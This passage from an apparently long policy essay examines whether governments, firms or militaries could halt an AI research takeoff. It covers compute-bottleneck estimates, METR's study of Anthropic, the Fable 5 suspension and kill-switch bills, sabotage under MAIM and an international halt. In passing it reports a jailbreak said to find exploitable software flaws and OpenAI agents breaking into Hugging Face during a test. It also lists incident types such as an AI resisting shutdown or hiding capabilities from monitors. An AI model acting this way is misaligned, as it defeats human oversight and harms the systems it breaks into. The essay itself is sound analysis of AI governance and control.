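Seizing installed chips cuts AI labour and experiments together, so if a government takes nine tenths of a project's chips, *R* falls to a tenth whatever the value of σ. Because research has diminishing returns, the pace of progress falls less, to about a quarter of its old level with λ = 0.6. In the accelerating example, where *r* is 1.2, the project would need about twenty doublings of its software, a millionfold improvement, to get back to its old speed, which would be a long delay. With σ at or below 1, and the same λ and β, it would never get back to that speed, so the seizure would be close to a cap. Taking all the chips would stop the loop in either case.

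The model measures the speed of improvement, but a project that loses most of its chips still has its current software. If that software later becomes ten times as efficient, a project with a tenth of its chips left can do as much AI research as it did with all of them, though it still cannot run as many experiments of a given size. Barnett especially worries about this because an AI model able to automate AI research could produce better algorithms through inference alone. He argues that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict research as well as hardware.

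### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period while wages rose, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to compute. A large shift would suggest that the two are good substitutes.

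In the basic specification, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with roughly 28% more research compute per employee, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of σ = 2.58. On this estimate, the need to run experiments would not stop a software takeoff.

Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw computation. A useful test of an idea for a large model may have to be nearly as large as the model. Since frontier models were growing, each experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. This specification gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra AI labour would add nothing without more experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a chip freeze would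 work, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which specification is right.

The data are also thin. For lack of better data, the paper assumes that every company in every year spent one third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it had changed a lot, the second specification could be badly wrong, as the paper acknowledges.

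The answer may also change once AI is doing the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers could extrapolate better from small experiments, reduce the compute each experiment needs through better software, or turn to methods that need fewer experiments. Very capable AI might be good at all of these. AI researchers would still need to test ideas, but measurements of how much compute limits human researchers may not apply to them.

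### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This follows from the model, in which λ times the growth rate of *R* must equal β times the growth rate of *A* when both grow steadily. An *r* of 1.2 means each doubling of research effort has produced 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of their ranges include one. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier work measured how much less computation it takes to *train* a model of a given quality, but Tadepalli relied mainly on how much less it takes to *run* one, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock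 of chips can support. He estimated that this efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

His model also requires AI to keep taking over research tasks that only humans could do before, as well as needing less compute to run. Otherwise the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research, while the efficiency gains are needed because each new task AI takes on uses some of the same chips. He measured progress in taking over tasks from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and found it probably fast enough, with a return of 3.45 when a return of 1 would be enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a software takeoff, and estimates of the efficiency gain alone differ by a factor of ten.

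His model leaves out experimental compute, so his result shows that a software takeoff is plausible if the bottleneck in the previous section does not limit progress, but doesn't test whether it does. His estimate of *r* also depends on what counts as a research input. If chips count alongside staff, research effort has grown about threefold a year, and dividing his efficiency gain by that gives an *r* of about 0.84.

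Every estimate of this kind comes from years in which compute was growing rapidly, which makes it hard to use them to predict what would happen under a freeze. Some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is much better than its predecessors when there is plenty of training compute but only slightly better when there is little. Part of what researchers recorded as software progress may therefore have been due to new chips.

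*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithm quality, *A*. If *T* is frozen at 100, raising *A* above 100 adds nothing, so the project would stop progressing at that point even if AI kept discovering better algorithms. The paper also suggests why a real freeze might be less effective. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, and under a freeze they would look for different ones. Nobody has had much reason to search for those algorithms yet, so we can't tell from the historical record how many there are.

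### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether today's AI speeds up research enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiplied three quantities: how much software improves with more research effort, how much AI capability improves with better software, and how much research effort rises with more capable AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one.

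They estimated the first at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third would then have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. They roughly estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's models between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which gained 16 points. Engineers surveyed at the company said AI made them four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain was real and AI had contributed nothing at the start, the increase comes to about 9% per point.

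They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so the latest points may have had a larger effect than the early ones. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect some accelerations to be temporary, because AI may improve only some of the steps in training, and the remaining steps would then limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

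Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

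None of these measures how much faster AI itself improves. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, particularly if code has become easy to write. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI it uses, and also shows that automated research takes up a growing share of the chips. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are hard to interpret, and an influential study in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced software developers slower. Anthropic has also sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Anthropic wrote that the trend led to fully autonomous AI development "given enough compute" and that "we are not there yet".

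### METR's study of Anthropic

Stronger evidence appeared on 5 November 2026, after Cunningham and colleagues had made their calculation. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, had spent eleven weeks examining confidential data at Anthropic. Cunningham works at METR, so the two assessments are not from entirely separate groups. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

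The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the benchmark result. Human researchers still directed the work and mostly used AI as an assistant. Those with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Under the calculation Cunningham and colleagues used to get 9%, such a doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about four and a half points higher than the older one. This again assumes that the employees' reports are accurate.

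METR's conclusions deserve some caution, partly because the study covers only one company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period began only in March 2024. The earlier trend therefore rests on about nineteen months of models. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the doubling applies to the kinds of task that people can easily measure. METR's overall range is a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

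The most important finding for the first premise is that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is good evidence that AI can speed up software progress, but much weaker evidence that a takeoff could happen without new chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before.

By a rough calculation, if training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as usual to keep AI progress at its previous overall pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better training algorithms add a gain of about threefold a year. Capability scores have tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, and on a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about 58% of that progress and algorithms 42%.

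If all of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration came from software, software is already advancing about three times as fast as it used to. A freeze would then leave Anthropic improving its models at about 1.3 times its pace before October 2025. This assumes that a freeze wouldn't slow software progress, which the compute bottleneck gives reason to doubt. If experiments on ever larger models have been producing the better software, a freeze would slow software progress too, and the overall pace would fall below the pre-October pace.

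## How governments, firms and armed forces could stop a project

The fifth premise of the blocking argument is that refusal would work. A project that people still run can be stopped because it has managers who can receive an order, suppliers who can end a contract and buildings that an army can reach. Some of these methods take hours and others take years, and they stop different things. A government can withdraw a model from public use in an evening, but a takeoff would happen in the research behind the model, which most existing powers, and most that legislators have proposed, barely restrict.

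### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations, while Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards for general use. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours later.

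The government acted because it had learned of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could use a jailbreak to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic disagreed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

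The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, but never one this broad. The order's legal basis was doubtful because the department had told companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the order cancelled.

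Commerce relaxed the ban on 26 June for some trusted partners of Mythos 5 and lifted it entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had made security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release.

The US government took one of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, using a law that Congress had not written for that purpose, and the company complied while saying the order was wrong. This is good evidence that an order to a law-abiding company works quickly, but weaker evidence about whether a government could halt a takeoff. The order did not mention training or cover Anthropic's other models, and American employees could still lawfully use the two models it did cover. It probably slowed research somewhat,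 since foreign employees lost access to the company's best tools for at least two weeks.

### Powers written for AI

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission explicit power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

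The Commission may also hear about a dangerous model early. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk", and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that mark. But the Commission's strongest power is over the European market, and a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep running it in Texas. The Act also exempts military uses and most research done before a model goes on sale. Its preamble leaves out models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company that used its best model only internally, to do AI research, might well argue that the Act did not cover it.

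The United States has no comparable statute. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and relies largely on auditors. The main proposal for a power to shut down models is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. In their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

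The bill would apply to a system if its training used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company running it offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

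The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
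- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. Before ordering a full shutdown, officials might have the company slow the model down, give it fewer chips, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version. The company would carry out the order itself, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, since the bill gives the department no access to the company's servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. It could later go to a federal appeals court. Inspectors could check that the company had complied.

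The bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $137 million a day, so a leading developer could afford the larger fine for a long time. The bill would also let the Attorney General go to court, and managers who ignored a judge's order would risk penalties other than fines.

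The bill's narrow scope is a bigger weakness than the size of its fines. It covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, so it would miss the firm in Hanson's UberTool story, which keeps its best tools to itself. The emergency actions it lists apply to running a model and giving people access to it, but not expressly to training a new one. The bill also requires that an incident has already happened, so a takeoff with no deaths and no visible disobedience would not trigger it. The bill lets the department widen the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but not the definition of an incident.

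Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count either. That exclusion could cover the breach that preceded the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the incident was no longer part of a test once the agents got out, but the bill does not settle the point.

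Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Fable 5 case suggests that the government could issue the order quickly. Thierer's point about detection is stronger, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and an intrusion may be over by then. He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

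On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, though in better conditions, because the November elections gave his party majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would apply to data centres rather than AI developers. A minister could shut down a data centre, or an AI system inside it, if the system posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have to install equipment for a shutdown and practise using it. The operator could resume only after reducing the danger and starting to monitor for further incidents. Computer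 Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported in May 2026 that 11 MPs supported the amendment and that the government had not endorsed it.

This approach would apply to a foreign developer's model as long as it ran in Britain, and it could stop training as easily as inference. But it might be slow, because ministers would have to give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court.

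| Measure | Status | Strongest order | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Withdraw or recall a model | Research before release; purely internal use |
| US export-control letter | Used in June 2026, lifted after 18 days | Bar all foreign users | Training; use by Americans |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee, November 2026 | Shut down a model | Models kept in-house; no power until an incident happens |
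| UK data-centre amendment | Proposed; no government backing in May 2026 | Close a data centre | Sites outside Britain |

In a real emergency, a government would go beyond this list. It could take over a site under emergency powers, or send the police and argue about the law afterwards. Specific legislation would still help, because officials would know in advance whom to call and what to ask for, and companies would already have built the off switch.

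### Firms that refuse supply

A cloud company can act about as fast as a government. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler roughly a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, which stayed offline for about a month until it found another host. A leading AI developer would find it harder to move, because few other providers could supply as many chips. Losing a cloud provider would therefore seriously harm OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent their hardware, but would not threaten Google or Meta, which own theirs.

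Chip makers act much more slowly. They can refuse new orders, but Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so it cannot remotely turn off the ones it has sold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware that could enforce limits on chips after they are sold its lowest grade for technical readiness, meaning not even functional prototypes exist.

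A chip maker also has to know who gets its chips through middlemen. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer when it faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Investors are slower still, because withholding new money does not close a site that is already built. When a shareholder sells shares in a listed company, someone else buys them and the company loses no cash, though a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise new money. Investors probably have the most influence just before a large fundraising. Bove suggests that this gave Anthropic a reason to end its dispute with Washington in June, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the risk that the government might turn its models off again threatened the sale.

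If one firm refuses to supply a project, a competitor can make the sale instead. A government order prevents this by binding all the suppliers at once, at least within one country. The is-informed letter is well suited to this purpose because officials can use it to tell every supplier, privately and on the same afternoon, to stop supplying the project.

### Sabotage and military force

A state that fears a project in a rival country can't rely on law or contracts to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) argued that no great power would let another race towards superintelligence unopposed. Other states would have reason to wreck the project first, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone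 might die if it didn't.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each state holds back from seeking AI dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade it, for example by tampering with the training data or the weights so that the model performs badly.
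3. Open cyberattacks hit the power plants or the cooling systems that a data centre needs.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The three authors thought that physical attacks would probably not be needed. To keep the standoff stable, they recommended that states make the steps clear to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect projects. Barnett and colleagues count the proposal among the few plans for a halt that are detailed enough to assess. They note that it also includes export controls and better security for model weights, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

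The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas under MAIM it threatens a preventive attack on a research programme and must judge how close the programme is to success. A state that judges wrongly may start an unnecessary war or act too late. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress if the decisive advance is an algorithm.

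Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact red line. AI companies employ many people and guard their secrets badly, so a competent intelligence service has a fair chance of learning that one of them is handing its research over to AI. This argument seems incomplete to me, because a state could detect a project in time and still fail to stop it.

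Destroying chips, like seizing them, slows research less than proportionally. If λ is 0.6, attackers would have to destroy nearly 70% of a project's chips to halve its pace. Large developers spread their chips over many sites, and the weights and algorithms would survive in backups. Attackers would have to strike again whenever the project rebuilt, probably against better defences.

Attacks on nuclear programmes also suggest that sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to stop it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq then committed itself to a larger and more secret weapons programme. A takeoff that needed one enormous training run would be easier to disrupt, because attackers could aim at a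 single site during a known period of months. The threat of sabotage could achieve more than delay if it persuaded a government not to start.

### Where the work goes when one country bans it

All these measures act on one project or within one country, so the work might move elsewhere. China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful test of this, because a powerful state tried to stop an activity that uses specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds an answer. The number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures how much hardware is running.

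Beijing announced its crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the results using location data from several large mining pools. China's recorded share of the world's hashrate fell from about 44% in May to zero by July. The world total fell by 38% in June, so most Chinese miners did switch off.

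Miners then moved many of the machines abroad. Between April and August, the American share of the hashrate rose from about 17% to 35%, and Kazakhstan's from about 8% to 18%. The global hashrate was back at its earlier peak by December, so the ban had reduced mining worldwide for about half a year.

Mining also reappeared in China, where the centre recorded 22% of the world's hashrate in September 2021, second only to the United States. Mining on that scale could not have started from nothing in a month, so the centre thought it likely that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location by routing their traffic through other countries. With the machines of the time, that much mining would have needed roughly two gigawatts, more than the largest AI data centre uses today, in a country whose government owns the grid and had ordered miners to stop.

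AI training would be much harder to hide in this way. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can spread small groups of machines across warehouses and disused factories. A frontier training run links many thousands of chips, usually in buildings that satellites can find. Moving abroad would also take longer. Miners could plug in their machines wherever they found cheap power, but an AI developer would need a new data centre and would have to get its chips past American export controls.

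The incentives differ too. Bitcoin's puzzle automatically becomes easier when miners leave, so the miners who stay earn more. AI development has no such rule, although a developer that continues while its rivals stop does gain a lead.

Running a finished model resembles Bitcoin mining much more closely than training one does. Small groups of machines can run a model separately, in ordinary buildings, and hide behind foreign addresses. The Bitcoin case therefore suggests that a national ban would be fairly effective at stopping large training runs at home, would do little to stop people from running existing models, and would push some training to any country willing to host it.

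### An international halt

The major powers would have to stop together to keep the work from moving elsewhere. Barnett describes a five-part regime through which they might do so, building on a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and other colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025.

1. States prohibit any training run above a set amount of computation.
2. They move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
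3. Devices and inspectors at those sites check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training.
4. States track the production of chips, so that new ones go only to monitored sites.
5. They restrict research that would undermine the limits, such as work on more efficient algorithms or on training across scattered sites.

Each state would enforce these rules at home and let others verify that it had done so. People could keep using existing models, which would make the halt cheaper and easier to accept.

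The draft treaty sets the training limit at 10^24 calculations, hundreds of times less than the largest runs of 2025 used, and requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, so nobody could break the training limit quickly on a single unmonitored cluster. But a cluster of that size can run a leading open model, so a group could run a dangerous model that had already leaked without exceeding either threshold.

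The limits on research matter because a fixed cap on training compute weakens every year as algorithms improve. A training run of 10^24 calculations could eventually match an earlier run a hundred times larger. This would take about four years on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, and less than fourteen months on the fastest. States would have to lower the cap repeatedly or slow the research.

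Research is also the hardest part to verify, because a new algorithm may exist only in somebody's notebook, whereas a data centre is visible in satellite images. Barnett suggests tracking the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, and thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing, at least while humans still do the research.

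Some of the tools needed to halt a project already exist. Barnett and colleagues graded 35 possible measures for a halt and found no technical obstacle to 15 of them, including data centre inspections, tracking of chip shipments and the verified closure of chip factories. Eight don't yet have working prototypes, including chips that report their own location and software that reliably detects what a chip is doing. Most of the plans they examined depend on at least one of these eight. If monitoring devices proved untrustworthy, states could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing AI as well.

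The same paper proposes a simpler halt, in which states stop producing advanced AI chips and do little else. Rivals could easily verify this because chip factories are few, huge and fragile, and one state might even be able to impose it alone. The paper suggests that the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades without limits on research, if it started soon enough. Barnett's later paper, which calls for limits on research, is much less optimistic. It fits the evidence on software progress better and accounts for the continued growth in the stock of chips.

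Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make a halt much harder or impossible and sorts them into four groups. He also judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | Ways to cheat the monitoring |
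| Weaker training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer computation at inference | Training across scattered sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without humans | | |
| Political obstacles | | Society's dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

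Barnett judges that eight of the fifteen developments could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, a step he considers almost impossible to reverse. The developments also reinforce one another. Untracked chips, for instance, are more dangerous when algorithms improve, because a smaller hidden cluster is then enough to train such a model. The political obstacles mostly concern whether leaders would agree to act, but refusing inspections also makes hidden chips harder to find.

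Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to carry out intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI would be harder to inspect in at least one respect, because states may keep chips in secret military data centres that they do not want a rival to enter. The rival could still learn some of what it needs to know from satellite images, power records and supply-chain records without going inside.

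Barnett does not know when the chance to impose a halt will end, and he doubts that anyone will recognise the moment. He therefore recommends some less drastic steps now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing from large cloud companies instead of owning chips, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. These steps would not slow AI much today, but a government that later decided to stop a project would know where the chips were.

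## Whether those in power would agree to act

The fourth premise of the blocking argument is that institutions that notice a takeoff would choose to cut it off. Governments can stop a company quickly when they want to, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. But to halt a takeoff, they would have to give up a technology they expect to make their countries richer and stronger, probably before anyone could prove it was dangerous.

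### Reasons to expect action

Leaders who believed that a takeoff might kill them would want to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected states to also fear being dominated by a rival's superintelligence. A government might fear a superintelligence owned by a domestic company for the same reason.

LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government then put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. This is evidence that American officials will punish a leading AI developer that defies them. It is not evidence that they want to slow AI down, because they were objecting to limits on their own use of it.

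Public alarm adds to the pressure on governments to act. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity" and half wanted development paused. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts in September to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, nearly two years after vetoing a bill that would have required one.

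Politicians can evidently change their minds on this subject within two years. But some of the people who tell pollsters that AI should pause might object to a pause that took away a tool they used at work.

### Rivalry between states

Suppose a national leader scores possible outcomes from 0 to 100. A catastrophe that kills everyone scores 0, a rival building a safe superintelligence first scores 30, a halt that everybody observes scores 80, and building a safe superintelligence first scores 100. The leader believes that any superintelligence, whoever builds it, has a probability *p* of causing the catastrophe.

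If the rival halts, carrying on alone is worth 100(1 − *p*), so the leader prefers to halt too only if *p* is above 20%. If the rival carries on, halting alone is worth 30(1 − *p*), which is always less than the 65(1 − *p*) from racing with an even chance of winning. A leader who puts *p* at 30% would therefore keep to a halt that inspectors could verify but would not stop alone, while a leader who puts it at 10% would cheat.

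The scores are invented, and the model includes no extra danger from racing. Stopping alone could become the better choice if haste made both sides careless, but with these scores racing would have to raise the risk from 30% to about 68%. Rivalry is therefore a serious obstacle to a halt by one country but a much smaller one to an agreed halt, provided the leaders on both sides take the danger seriously and can check on each other.

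Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagree about what follows for the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully people build AI. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

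Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Much of the dispute is over whether researchers can make superintelligence safe before the United States loses its lead. If they can, the United States could slow down alone and still finish first.

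Countries without a leading developer have even less to gain from stopping alone. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch by mid-September. Switching off systems in Britain would not stop those in the United States, as the article's title suggests.

### Profit, dependence and lobbying

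Companies face a similar problem, but with customers and shareholders instead of voters. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the two companies' promises to slow down unsettled some of their startup customers. If those customers left, their business would go to a developer that had made no such promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the industry, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the race also encourages others to race.

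Companies do not always put profit first. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later it announced a delay to its next flagship model. It could afford the delay because it had just raised the money, and a company that still needed funds might have chosen differently.

Dependence on AI services makes cutting them off more harmful every year. The Centre for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that the June order was meant to stop cyberattacks but hurt the people defending against them, who were using the same models. During a takeoff, AI would be more useful than ever, and hospitals, banks and armies might all rely on it for work that nobody else could take over at short notice. Halting only training, as in Barnett's plan, would avoid much of this harm.

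Companies also lobby against rules that would bind them. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Silicon Valley investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into political committees opposed to strict AI regulation. Fifteen months later Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A company can favour limits in principle and still fight any particular bill.

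Finally, the people who would have to agree see the danger differently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Lieu saw a case for emergency shutdown powers. Thierer told Reason that the agents had mostly done what someone directed them to do and found some software flaws along the way. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposed a collective slowdown even after the heads of several leading laboratories had backed one. People who disagree about whether a completed attack was a warning will probably disagree more about a takeoff that has not yet hurt anybody.

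### Elites who would rather keep the system

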